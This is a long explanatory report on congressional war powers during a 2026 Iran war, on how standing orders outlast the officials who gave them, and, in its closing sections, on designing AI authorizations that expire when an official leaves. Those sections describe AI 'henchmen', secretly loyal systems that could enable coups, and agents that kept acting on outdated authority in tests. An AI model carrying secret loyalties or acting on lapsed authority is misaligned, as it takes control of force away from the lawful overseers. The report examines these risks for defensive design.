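Support for ending the war grew slightly in Congress before the elections. Seven House Republicans voted for the September resolution, up from four in the summer. In the Senate, Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against the war for the first time. He said that on July 10 he had given the administration 60 days to convince him that the war was on track, and that it first contacted him only the week before the vote. Cassidy had gone back to opposing such measures, and John Fetterman was the only Democrat to vote no. Another Democrat was absent, but even with her vote the resolution would have failed on a tie.

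Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in November. Zengerle (2026), in *Explainer-Can a new US Congress mean an end to the Iran war?*, reported that Trump accepted that the war had contributed to the defeat. He insisted both that he had already won the war and that it would continue.

By December the conflict had become mainly a blockade with occasional shooting. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported on December 4 that the navy had redirected at least 163 vessels. American forces had destroyed Iranian mine-laying drones on November 29 and December 3, and more tankers had come under attack in the strait. Trump argued that the blockade was working so well that he didn't need to resume military action or make a deal. He was repeating the premise of his May letter, that only bombing counts as fighting, but a blockade is an act of war under international law.

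### What the concurrent resolution changed

Most lawyers think that H. Con. Res. 86 did not legally oblige Trump to withdraw, because of the Supreme Court's ruling in *Chadha*. It may matter in another way, which depends on a case from 1952. During the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Court ruled against him. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote separately that a president's power rises and falls with the position Congress has taken. Courts now usually judge disputed claims of presidential power by his three categories:

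| Position of Congress | Power of the president | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication | At its maximum: his own powers plus whatever Congress can delegate | Attacking al-Qaeda under the 2001 AUMF |
| Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority | Uncertain, in a "zone of twilight" where the silence of Congress may help him in practice | A single air strike that Congress ignores |
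| The action conflicts with the expressed or implied will of Congress | At its "lowest ebb": his own powers minus those of Congress over the matter | Fighting on after the 60-day limit |

Just Security places the Iran war in the last category because Trump was already acting against a statute, the War Powers Resolution, and Congress then removed any doubt by directing him to stop. Anderson is more cautious about that directive. Because Jackson wrote of the "implied will" of Congress, Anderson thinks a measure without the force of law can still be evidence of that will. It could weaken a president's position within the zone of twilight, or perhaps push him out of it.

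The resolution also undercuts the executive's theory of its powers. Justice Department lawyers hold that a president may use force without Congress if an important national interest is at stake and the operation falls short of a war in its "nature, scope, and duration". They rely less on the words of the Constitution than on practice, arguing that presidents have used force alone for two centuries and Congress has accepted it. The idea comes from Justice Felix Frankfurter's opinion in the steel case, which allowed a long and unchallenged practice to count as a "gloss" on the president's power. A vote by both chambers to remove the troops challenges that practice. The executive cannot easily dismiss the vote as mere opinion, because its lawyers have often cited nonbinding resolutions as evidence when Congress supported a president.

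Trump's lawyers could respond that Congress directed him to remove forces "from hostilities", and his position on June 23 was that there were none. The resolution also exempted forces needed to defend the United States or its partners from imminent attack, and he called the July strikes defensive. But the exemption required him to respect the 60-day limit, so it did not help him after September 7. His lawyers could also argue that if the resolution matters only as evidence of what Congress wants, later votes are evidence too. The Senate refused to pass similar measures on June 24, in July and in September, so a judge might conclude that Congress clearly opposed the war for only one day and was divided for the rest of the year.

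### The NIAC Action lawsuit

On September 24, as the Senate prepared to vote, NIAC Action, the lobbying arm of the National Iranian American Council, sued the administration in federal court in Washington, asking the judge to declare the war illegal. According to Hurowitz, the group based its claim on the constitutional power of Congress to declare war, as Dellums had in 1990.

Dellums lost partly because a majority of Congress had not asked for relief. Several judges have suggested they might decide a war powers case if Congress and the president had reached a "constitutional impasse", and Anderson argues that a resolution without the force of law can help prove one. In 1979, when members of Congress sued over the end of a defense treaty with Taiwan, Justice Lewis Powell thought the case was not ready because the Senate had not passed a resolution objecting. NIAC Action can cite a resolution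 that both chambers passed.

The group still needs standing. Fear for relatives in Iran is a serious harm, but a court may find that it is not the kind of personal injury that a ruling in Washington would reliably remedy. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

Anderson suggests other plaintiffs with a more conventional injury. Public universities in California and Virginia may have to refund tuition to students the military calls up mid-semester, and the Supreme Court has recently allowed states to sue over financial losses to institutions they run. In a suit based on the 60-day limit, a judge could also skip the question that stopped the El Salvador case in 1982, because Trump admitted in his May letter that hostilities began on February 28. The judge would only have to decide whether the hostilities had ended and whether Congress could constitutionally require Trump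 to end them.

### Did the law make a difference?

In May, Goldsmith thought the War Powers Resolution was having some influence. The administration had made unusually broad claims of presidential power, yet it wrote to Congress on the day of the limit and claimed to have complied. He presumes the administration feared how Congress would react if it called the limit unconstitutional. Anderson calls this behavior "conspicuous compliance", in which the president stretches the law but also adjusts the pace and size of the operation to make the stretch look plausible.

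The letters are weak evidence because they barely restricted Trump. He could keep the blockade after the first letter and resume bombing after the second.

The votes are better evidence. Republican leaders controlled the agenda in both chambers and did not want the votes, so most would probably never have taken place without the fast-track procedures. The limit itself seems to have changed at least one vote. Collins, who was running for re-election, supported a resolution for the first time on April 30 because, she said, continuing past 60 days would be unlawful. Tillis called his own 60-day period arbitrary, but it was surely no coincidence that it matched the legal limit.

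Other pressures pushed in the same direction. The war raised the price of gasoline, and the Congressional Budget Office put its cost at more than $38 billion by August 1. Anderson also mentions that challengers backed by Trump had beaten several Republican incumbents, who then had less reason to be loyal to him. House votes against the war rose only from 213 in April to 220 in September, even though voters turned strongly against it that year.

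There is little sign that the limit shortened the fighting. Trump ordered the ceasefire 24 days before the deadline, and he suspended Project Freedom because diplomats asked him to. He let the second deadline pass with the blockade in place. He might have resumed bombing before July if he had not just told Congress in writing that the war was over, but nobody outside the administration can know that. The law's clearest effect was to put members of Congress on record before an election, which probably hurt some of the war's supporters but did not end the war.

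### The bills to rewrite the War Powers Resolution

Just Security recommends starting reform from two bills from the Biden years. One is the National Security Powers Act, the Senate bill that would count remote and intermittent force as hostilities. The other is the first part of the National Security Reform and Accountability Act, which Jim McGovern, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House in 2021 and 2022 with bipartisan support. The two bills differ in some details but work in much the same way.

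Under the bills, a president could still act alone to repel a sudden attack on American territory, forces or citizens, or to meet a concrete and immediate threat of one, but would need authorization to continue after 20 days instead of 60. Any other use of force would require authorization before it began. The bills also define what it means to "introduce" forces into hostilities. The Senate bill would require a fuller report within seven days of the fighting, because a president can now send a two-page letter and then tell Congress nothing more until the 60 days are up.

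The most important change is the automatic funding cut-off. Without authorization, the president could not lawfully spend money on the operation, even if Congress did not vote again. The bills would apply the kind of ban that ended the bombing of Cambodia in 1973 to every unauthorized war, backed by the criminal penalties of the Anti-Deficiency Act.

Under these rules, Trump would have needed a vote before February 28. If he had called the first strikes self-defense, his funding would have run out around March 20, more than two weeks before the ceasefire. He could not have relied on the pause in the shooting on May 1, because intermittent force would still have counted.

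McGovern's bill would also make it easier for courts to hear war powers cases. It could help plaintiffs overcome the political question doctrine, since Congress would be telling judges that it wanted them to decide these cases. But the standing requirement comes from the Constitution, and Congress can't abolish it by statute.

One objection is that 20 days is too short. Congress may be slow or divided, and an enemy could wait out the deadline, as Nixon warned about the 60-day limit. Just Security replies that Congress acts fast when the danger is real. Congress declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor and passed the 2001 AUMF in three days, but both votes followed attacks on American soil and were almost unanimous. A war like Kosovo, on which the House tied, is a harder case. Under the bills, such a war would end because Congress could not agree on it. People who think a president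 should need a majority to go to war will see that as the purpose of the law, while those who worry more about paralysis will see it as the main defect.

Presidents could also call almost any use of force defensive, as Trump did in July. Just Security argues that a short limit reduces the temptation, because the label would give them less extra time. It notes that before the 1991 Gulf War, William Barr, then a senior Justice Department official, proposed a legal theory for fighting without a vote in Congress: put troops in harm's way, then invoke self-defense. But executive branch lawyers would still decide first what counted as an attack, and they would also decide whether the funding ban applied. The Justice Department, which would have to prosecute violations, answers to the president, so the threat of prosecution would mainly deter officials who expected a different administration to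 examine their conduct later.

Trump would presumably veto either bill, and supporters would need two thirds of both chambers to override him. They could try to win over some Republicans by making the new rules take effect only under the next president, whose party nobody yet knows, but then the rules would not constrain Trump in Iran.

### What Congress could do from January 2027

Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3. House leaders can then bring up a joint resolution without a fast-track procedure, so Congress could send Trump an order to end the war. He would almost certainly veto it, and Democrats do not have the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, concludes that even their large election win does not give them a direct way to end the war.

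A new concurrent resolution could be stronger than H. Con. Res. 86. Anderson proposed in June that Congress state in the text that the war violates the 60-day limit. Some courts have suggested that such a statement would influence how they read the law. Congress could also list the activities it opposes, including the blockade, so that the president could not say they aren't hostilities. And it could authorize a lawsuit in its own name. Individual members have repeatedly lacked standing, but the Supreme Court has suggested that Congress or one of its chambers might have it when the injury is to the institution, though neither has yet brought such a suit over a war.

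Congress has more power over money because Trump needs new laws to get it. In the summer, senators who opposed the war blocked a floor vote on the annual defense bill. Political Wire's *Republicans Weigh Limits On Trump's Iran War* (2026), quoting CNN, reported that by late November leading senators of both parties were discussing a trade in which the Pentagon would get tens of billions of dollars to replace what it had spent, and Congress would cut off money for future offensive operations against Iran. On December 5, ABC News' *Democrats see new leverage to restrict Trump's war in Iran* (2026) reported that a possible government shutdown had given Democrats more leverage. Their leverage grows in January. Until then, Republicans could in theory pass war money through reconciliation, a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster, but they would need majorities in both chambers.

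Trump's first term provides a precedent. After he vetoed the Yemen resolution in 2019, the same coalition added limits on some American activities to later defense legislation, which he signed because he needed the rest of it.

A shutdown alone would not stop the war, because even without new funding the law lets the government continue work that protects life and property, and troops keep serving. To stop it, Congress would have to write a ban and get Trump to sign it. The administration has called both its escorts and its July strikes defensive, and Trump speaks as if the blockade were not military action. A ban on "offensive operations" that did not mention the blockade might therefore not affect most of the present conflict.

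Democrats would also have to be careful about what they funded. Many will not want to deny the Pentagon replacement missiles while Iran is still firing on ships. But if Congress pays for those missiles, it will need to state that the money does not authorize the war. Otherwise the executive could treat the funding as permission, as it did over Kosovo.

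## What happens to standing orders when the official who gave them leaves

Congress wrote most of the time limits described so far. Presidents and ministers also give standing orders, which apply until further notice and can outlast the people who gave them. A government can let such an order bind until someone revokes it, or have it end when its author leaves office. Under English law, almost all of a monarch's appointments once ended with the reign, and Parliament took more than two centuries to abolish that rule. American presidents' orders stay in force until someone revokes them. Britain still ends one kind of order when its author leaves office, the sealed instructions that each prime minister writes for the nuclear missile submarines.

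### The demise of the Crown

Lawyers call the end of a reign the demise of the Crown. English judges treated it like the death of a private person who had appointed others to act for him. Harrison, a Queensland barrister, quotes the legal historian William Holdsworth: "At the delegator's death the delegation ceased." Ministers, judges and army officers lost their posts, and Parliament, which the monarch had summoned to give advice, was dissolved.

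When an English monarch died, even lawsuits stopped, as Townsend recounts in *Government dies with the sovereign no more*. Each suit began with a writ in the monarch's name, so the plaintiff had to pay for a new handwritten writ. Henry VIII's death in 1547 halted every case in the royal courts. Parliament changed the law that year so that private suits could continue, but until 1702 criminal prosecutions still lapsed when a monarch died.

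Samuel Johnson, the eighteenth-century writer, saw an advantage in the old rule. A judge could become corrupt without leaving legal evidence, or grow unfit for the job with age. In a passage that the Solicitors Journal's *From the archive* (1952) quotes, Johnson thought it desirable that people could be "delivered from him by a new king". Supporters of sunset clauses make much the same argument, that if an appointment ends by itself, nobody has to prove that something went wrong with it.

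The rule that commissions ended when the monarch died was dangerous when two people claimed the throne. In the mid-1690s Parliament feared that supporters of the deposed James II would assassinate William III. Every army officer would have lost his commission just as James tried to return. Parliament responded by keeping civil and military commissions in force for six months after a monarch's death.

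The *Succession to the Crown Act 1707* gave similar protection to the new kingdom formed that year by the union of England and Scotland. Queen Anne had no surviving children. Her Protestant heir lived in Hanover, in northern Germany, while the Catholic claimant, James Stuart, was much closer, in France. Under the Act, whose text appears in Heraldica's *Regency Acts, 1706 to 1953*, Parliament, the Privy Council and nearly all officials would continue for six months after Anne's death unless her successor dismissed them sooner. If Parliament was not sitting when she died, it had to meet at once.

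Seven senior officials would govern until the successor arrived, together with anyone the heir had named in advance. The heir signed three copies of the list, which were sealed and sent to the heir's representative in London, the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Lord Chancellor. The Privy Council was to open them only when Queen Anne died, and the heir could replace the list at any time before then. These temporary rulers could not dissolve Parliament without the new monarch's express direction, and they would commit treason if they approved changes to certain laws protecting the established churches. Anne died on August 1, 1714, and the system worked for the seven weeks until George I landed at Greenwich.

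### The Act of 1901

Six months gave a new monarch time to reappoint people, but someone still had to make the reappointments. The *Demise of the Crown Act 1727* also had to clarify that the law covered people appointed by the Prince of Wales as well as by the monarch. Parliament gave colonial officials 18 months instead of six in 1830 and exempted army officers in 1837. In 1867 it ended the automatic dissolution of Parliament after a monarch's death.

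Queen Victoria died on January 22, 1901, after more than 63 years on the throne, so hardly anyone in office had experience of the rule that officials needed reappointment when the monarch died. Sir Robert Finlay, the Attorney General, told the Commons that justices of the peace were among those who needed reappointment within six months, according to Hansard (1901), the record of parliamentary debates. The six-month period did not apply in the protectorates, territories that Britain controlled but did not legally count as its own. Finlay warned that following the old rule there would cause "an entire paralysis of all government". In practice, he explained in Hansard's *Second Reading* debate, officials there ignored the rule and took the risk that the new king would not approve what they had done.

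The rule also gave the opposition a way to challenge ministers. MPs who accepted certain Crown offices had to win their seats again, and Edward VII had reappointed his mother's ministers. William O'Doherty, an Irish member, argued that each of them owed £500 for every vote he had cast since his reappointment. Finlay rejected this but conceded that opinions could differ on whether reappointment required a new election.

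The *Demise of the Crown Act 1901* settled this by providing that the demise of the Crown does not affect the holding of any office or make a fresh appointment necessary. It became law on July 2, less than three weeks before the six months ran out, and Parliament backdated it to Victoria's death. Wortley, in *Why did Queen's Counsel automatically become King's Counsel?*, uses it to explain why senior barristers changed title overnight in September 2022 without new paperwork. Law & Religion UK's *Oath of allegiance on demise of the Crown* (2022) notes that Parliament still meets immediately under the 1707 Act when a monarch dies.

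Finlay stressed that the king could still dismiss officials who held their posts at his pleasure. The Act of 1901 changed only what happened if the new monarch did nothing. Officials now kept their posts without a fresh appointment, where previously they would eventually have lost them.

### The American rule

In January 2000, a year before Bill Clinton left office, the White House asked the Justice Department whether a presidential directive had the same legal force as an executive order. Randolph Moss, acting head of the department's Office of Legal Counsel, answered in *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) that the document's title made no difference. He wrote that both kinds of order stay in force under the next president unless their text provides otherwise, because a directive "issues from the Office of the Chief Executive", which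 continues when a president leaves. English judges, by contrast, had once treated a king's orders as those of a mortal man.

Moss relied mostly on past practice. One of his examples is an energy-saving program that President Ford ordered on November 4, 1976, two days after losing the election to Jimmy Carter. The order covered the fiscal year ending the following September, and Carter was president for more than eight months of that year.

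This is the executive branch's own view, but presidents have little reason to dispute it, since they can revoke an inherited order whenever they like. But old orders pile up. In January 2009 a Justice Department official asked whether an undated memo from Lyndon Johnson about lie detectors was still binding. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Status of Presidential Memorandum Addressing the Use of Polygraphs* (2009) concluded that it was not. The reasons were that Johnson had never issued it as a directive and nobody at the time had thought it had legal effect, not that he had left office 40 years earlier.

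### Eisenhower's nuclear instructions

President Eisenhower's order on the use of nuclear weapons remained in force after he left office. In the 1950s American leaders worried that a Soviet attack on Washington could kill the president before he ordered a response. Eisenhower responded with predelegation, which is advance permission to use force without a fresh order. He approved guidelines in May 1957 and detailed instructions for senior commanders in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

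Eisenhower worried about accidents and misunderstandings, and he repeatedly tightened the wording of the instructions. He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read them. Burr (2001) explains in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* that a commander's authority to act alone would end as soon as he could reach the president "or other person empowered to act in his stead". This was a kind of time limit, but it applied only once an attack had begun. The instructions themselves had no known end date, and their wording covered whoever was president at the time.

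John F. Kennedy took office on January 20, 1961. That month his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a subordinate commander who faced a large Russian military action and could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy let the instructions stand, and they were in force during the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In January 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told other officials that a commander might mistake an accidental nuclear explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that predelegation was "not in the US interest", but Kennedy still did not cancel it.

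Lyndon Johnson inherited the instructions when Kennedy was assassinated in November 1963. The Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed him on an updated version more than three months later, and he approved it on March 26, 1964, on McNamara's recommendation. He understood it to be "basically the same" as Eisenhower's. Bundy, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, summarized its terms that September:

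| Emergency | Did the commander have to try to reach the president? | Permitted nuclear response |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States by air or from space | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Against military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack from the sea | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Against military targets in the air or at sea |
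| Nuclear attack on the United States | Yes, with every effort | A strategic attack on the Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | Yes, with every effort that did not endanger his command | Against the attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

Bundy wrote this during an election campaign. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, had been talking about predelegation, and on September 16 Johnson replied in a speech that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy warned him that this was inaccurate and could get him accused of deception, but Johnson did not correct it, so voters had no way of knowing that an order from two presidents earlier was still in force.

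Johnson changed the instructions only in October 1968, three months before he left office. Clark Clifford, by then the defense secretary, told him that the existing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, and required a nuclear reply to a conventional attack, according to the *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968). This seems to conflict with Bundy's 1964 summary, which did not mention China and ruled out striking the Soviet Union over an assault on forces abroad. Much of the text is still secret, so the reason is unclear. Clifford recommended allowing a limited response and answering conventional attacks with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, told Johnson that the old version "was dangerous", and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

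The commanders received their briefings on November 4, the day before Richard Nixon won the election, so the revised orders applied mainly to Nixon's presidency. Johnson's staff apparently passed the papers to Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, found no record of whether Nixon kept or changed the instructions. The National Security Archive cites research by Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, indicating that some form of predelegation lasted until at least the late 1980s.

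Kennedy's record shows how much it matters whether standing orders continue by default. Both his national security adviser and his defense secretary saw serious danger in the instructions, but he could keep them by doing nothing. If the instructions had ended with Eisenhower's presidency, Kennedy would have had to sign an order that Bundy was warning him about. He might well have signed it, since nobody had found another way to deter an attack on Washington, and Johnson did sign one. But the flaws that alarmed Rostow in 1968 might have come to light sooner if each new president had been required to approve the text in his first week.

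The old English rule, though, would have defeated the purpose of these instructions, which existed largely for the case in which the president was dead. If they had lapsed at his death, the commanders would have lost their authority just when they were supposed to use it.

### The strike rules of January 2021

In 2017, his first year in office, President Trump replaced Obama's rules for killing terrorism suspects outside war zones. Under the new rules, the White House approved general conditions for each country and let commanders in the field decide on individual strikes.

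Those rules stayed in force when Trump left office at noon on January 20, 2021. They stopped operating because Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, quietly imposed temporary limits the same day. *Today's Headlines and Commentary* (Sewell, 2021) summarizes a *Washington Post* report that the military and the CIA now had to ask the White House before trying to kill or capture suspects in places such as Somalia, Yemen and Libya. If Sullivan had not acted, commanders could lawfully have kept choosing targets under Trump's rules.

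The public did not hear of the change until March 2021. The Stimson Center's *Redraw the Limits on Lethal Force Against Terror Groups* (2021) describes the Biden administration's release of a redacted copy of Trump's rules that spring. Biden did not issue permanent rules until October 2022, more than 20 months after the temporary ones. The permanent rules required the president's approval to add a suspect to the target list, Miller reported in *New Biden counterterror strategy puts limits on drone use*. In February 2025, CBS News reported that Trump had relaxed the rules again after returning to office.

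Commanders still had orders to follow after Biden's team changed the rules. They could propose strikes but needed approval before carrying them out. The incoming officials already knew about the old rules and disliked them, which helped. New presidents are less likely to revoke an order if it is secret or obscure, or if they have more urgent things to do.

### The letters of last resort

Britain has four submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and one is always on patrol. Normally only the prime minister can order a launch, and the order would go to the submarine by radio. An enemy might destroy the government first, so each new prime minister handwrites a letter to the commander of each submarine with instructions for that case. Former officials have described the choices as retaliating, not retaliating, letting the commander decide, or putting the submarine under the command of an ally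 such as the United States.

The letter stays in a safe on board. The commander may open it only after establishing that the government no longer exists and that the prime minister and anyone named to decide in their place are dead. One check is reportedly whether BBC radio is still broadcasting. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened. The successor is briefed by senior officials and writes a new set, usually as one of the first duties of the job.

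The letters serve much the same purpose as Eisenhower's instructions, but death and departure affect them differently. If an attack kills the prime minister and there is no successor, the letter remains valid because it was written for that situation. It loses its purpose when a successor can write another.

Destroying the letters unopened also prevents a new prime minister from simply leaving the old orders in place. Lyndon Johnson approved a text that officials had updated for him, and later presidents have renewed the emergency declared in September 2001 every year. A new prime minister has no earlier letter to copy and has to decide alone what the commander should do, though the decision may be the same as the predecessor's.

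The letters are easy to replace on submarines in port, but nobody can deliver a handwritten letter to the one submerged at sea, and the government has not published how it handles this. Presumably the old letter stays in the safe until the submarine comes home. Recent patrols have lasted five months or more. Liz Truss was prime minister for only 49 days in 2022, so a submarine that sailed shortly before she took office could have carried Boris Johnson's letter for her whole term.

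The likely gap, then, is a period when the submarine carries orders from the former prime minister. The letter would matter in that period only if an attack destroyed the government and killed the new prime minister and any deputies before the submarine returned. Until such an attack, the new prime minister can command the submarine by radio. A commander with an outdated letter is probably safer than one with none, although a new prime minister who had promised never to retaliate might disagree.

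### How to end an order without leaving a gap

The old English rule failed mainly because it removed officers along with their orders, leaving the new monarch thousands of appointments to renew. When a prime minister's letters of last resort lapse, only one permission ends. The submarine officers keep their posts, the ordinary chain of command continues, and the successor has four short letters to write. Ending permissions when the official who gave them leaves therefore suits a few powerful permissions much better than the everyday business of government.

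An order is also less likely to leave a gap if it ends when a successor arrives, rather than when its author dies or leaves. Parliament did something similar in 1707, when it let officials continue for a limited time but allowed the new monarch to remove them sooner. It also gave the temporary rulers narrower powers than the monarch's. Similarly, a permission to use force could let commanders defend their troops until the successor arrives, but not start new attacks.

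Forces also need to know what to do once their permission has ended. In 2021 commanders had to ask the White House before a strike, which works well when there is time to ask. It would not have worked for Eisenhower's commanders, whose instructions assumed there might be nobody to ask. A nuclear permission therefore needs a replacement ready before it ends.

Under Moss's opinion, a president's order outlasts the president unless its text says otherwise. A president could therefore give commanders authority that ends at noon on the next inauguration day, or earlier if a successor takes over, and require them to ask the White House after that. A new president who wanted to keep the authority would have to sign a new order. Otherwise it would lapse, even if the new president did not know it existed.

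## Whether an AI system's authorization could lapse when an official leaves

A president can already write an order to commanders that ends on inauguration day. An AI system could hold a permission with the same end date, and software could check the date each time the system tried to act. An unexpected departure, such as a resignation, is harder to handle because someone has to record it and the system has to receive the update. No government appears to run weapons on permissions tied to an official's time in office. Most of the published research concerns software agents that send email, change customer records or publish code, so applying it to the use of force is an inference.

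### Why a departed official's permission matters

The secret bombing of Cambodia depended on people like Major Hal Knight, who eventually reported the bombing to a senator. An AI system in Knight's job would have alerted the senator only if someone had designed it to do so.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a leader who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Officials who break the law also risk prison or a lawsuit. An AI agent, a system that does computer work as a person would, faces neither risk. The article uses the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its principal but not to the law. Such an agent would avoid illegal acts mainly to keep its principal out of trouble.

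One of their examples is a prison run by an AI warden. If a human warden forges a doctor's note to withhold medicine and a prisoner goes blind, the prisoner can sue under a federal civil rights statute. If an AI warden does the same, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the statute allows suits only against a "person" and the state may be immune.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally, and that some systems could have secret loyalties. If a dismissed defense secretary's systems kept taking his orders, his successor would not control the weapons. A permission that expired when he left office would remove the systems' formal reason to obey him. It would probably do little against a secret loyalty, because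 whoever built one would be unlikely to make it depend on a valid permission.

A less dramatic but probably more common danger is that officials forget an old authorization exists. Eisenhower's nuclear instructions stayed in force under later presidents. An AI system could act on an old permission many times a day without anyone rereading it.

Human refusal doesn't always work, though. Knight falsified the records before he reported them, and American crews kept bombing Yugoslavia after the 60-day limit. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that designers can choose how an AI agent behaves, which nobody can do with people. They want the law to require agents in high-stakes roles, such as government, to refuse illegal orders. They doubt that banning AI from government would be better, partly because officials may need trusted AI systems to supervise other AI systems.

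### What American policy requires

The US military is adopting AI quickly. In June 2026, President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to speed up their use of it (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). A Pentagon memo of November 30 sets a target date of October 1, 2027 for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to be operating (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

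The main policy on such weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A weapon must also complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

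This is a time limit on force, but it applies to each engagement separately, and an engagement may last minutes. A drone boat could fight a thousand engagements, each within its permitted time and area, under a general order from a secretary who left office years earlier.

Congress may soon write parts of the directive into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the rules the Senate Armed Services Committee put in its draft of the annual defense bill in June. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and the military would have to record how the system selected its targets. The draft would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The bill was still pending on October 6, the date of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal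 Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), and Congress had not finished it by the November elections.

The shutdown rule is a form of revocation, because someone has to decide to stop the system and be able to reach it. None of the requirements the Arms Control Association lists would end a system's authority on a set date or when an official leaves.

### How a signed authorization works

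Designers could put an end date in a permission layer, a program outside the AI model that checks each request before the system acts. They could also train the model itself to stop when its authority ends. The permission layer is easier to specify and test.

The layer would act only on a signed authorization. The official has a secret number, called a private key, and uses it to compute a signature from the text of the authorization. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but producing one requires the private key. If somebody changes the end date, the signature no longer matches and the layer rejects the authorization. The model can request an attack, but it cannot sign its own authorization because it does not have the private key.

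For a group of armed drone boats, the authorization might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Issuing office and signer | Secretary of Defense, with the name of the person who signed |
| System | Twelve numbered drone boats |
| Start | March 1, noon |
| End | April 30, noon |
| Scope | Attack vessels laying mines in a marked stretch of sea |
| Condition | Valid only while the signer holds the office |

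*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for everyday agents. It builds on OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets, for example, a calendar service read a traveler's itinerary from an airline. The user signs a delegation token that identifies the agent and can limit what it may do. The token should also give an expiry time or an address where other services can check whether the user has withdrawn it.

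South and colleagues note that OAuth's designers needed access to continue while the user was away. This is convenient for a calendar, but if a weapon's authorization worked the same way, the permission would continue after an official left for good unless it had an end date or somebody withdrew it.

An authorization also has to distinguish the office from the person who holds it. If a secretary signs with a key that belongs to the office, the signature remains valid under the next secretary, much as presidential directives stay in effect after a president leaves. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that checks an AI agent's authority against the same record an organization keeps for its human delegates, and repeats the check each time someone relies on that authority. If the organization removed an official from the record, the official's agents would presumably lose their authority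 at the next check.

An agent may also delegate work to other agents. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, cryptographic limits can keep each agent from receiving more authority than the agent that delegated to it. The end date would have to pass down the chain too, or the other agents could keep working after the first had stopped.

### Expiry, revocation and clocks

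Revoking a permission requires getting a message to every system that holds it, whereas a permission with an expiry date lapses without a message if the system has a working clock. A drone boat that has lost its radio link will still stop when its authorization expires on April 30, but it will not receive notice if the secretary resigns in March.

Engineers can narrow that gap with short-lived credentials. The secretary's authorization lasts 60 days, but each boat also needs a daily pass from a server, which issues it only after checking that the secretary is still in office. If the secretary resigns, a boat can stay authorized until the record is updated and the last pass issued before then expires. If the update takes two hours and a pass lasts 24 hours, the boat stays authorized for at most 26 hours after the resignation, plus a little for clock error.

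In return, the boat must make contact every day. If it has to work through a week of radio silence, its passes must last a week, and it could then act for up to a week on a departed secretary's authority. Every design faces this tradeoff, because a system that keeps its full powers during a long loss of contact also keeps them if the official resigns in that time. The British submarine that carries a former prime minister's letter until it returns to port is an extreme case.

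Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, works out how far clock error can extend a pass in a related scheme. An approval service issues a single-use pass for one exact action, and the system that performs the action uses up the pass as it does so. If the pass lasts for a time τ and every clock is within ε of a common time, nobody can use the pass later than τ + 2ε after the service issues it. For a one-hour pass and clocks accurate to a second, the limit is one hour and two seconds. Withdrawing the approval does not cancel a pass already issued, so the pass can outlast the approval.

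This limit depends on accurate clocks. Ships and aircraft often get the time from navigation satellites, so a system that has lost contact may also have lost its best source of time. If its clock runs slow, every permission lasts longer than intended. Designers would probably want a protected onboard clock that can't be set back, and a rule that the system treats its permission as expired if it can't confirm the time.

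Renewing the 60-day authorization could require several people. In a threshold scheme, a minimum number of key-holders, such as three of five, must take part to produce a valid signature. Any three can renew the authorization or, by refusing, block its renewal. If the scheme requires four of the five, two can block renewal by refusing, but an attack that kills two key-holders would also prevent it.

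Who holds the keys matters more than how many keys there are. If the president can fire all five keyholders, renewal could become as routine as the yearly notice that continues a national emergency. If renewal required four of the five keys and leaders of Congress held two, they could let the permission lapse without passing a law. After *Chadha*, courts would probably not let Congress impose that arrangement by statute, though a president might agree to it.

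### How AI agents behaved when their authority changed

Software that checks a permission only when a task begins will miss later changes. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) reports scripted tests in which an agent's authority expired, was withdrawn, or changed in its terms before the final operation. Software that relied on the earlier check stopped none of the 112 operations with outdated authorization. A version that checked again at each sensitive step stopped all 112 and still let legitimate work resume in every case tested. The tests ran on local machines, so they are weak evidence about a large fleet with unreliable radio links.

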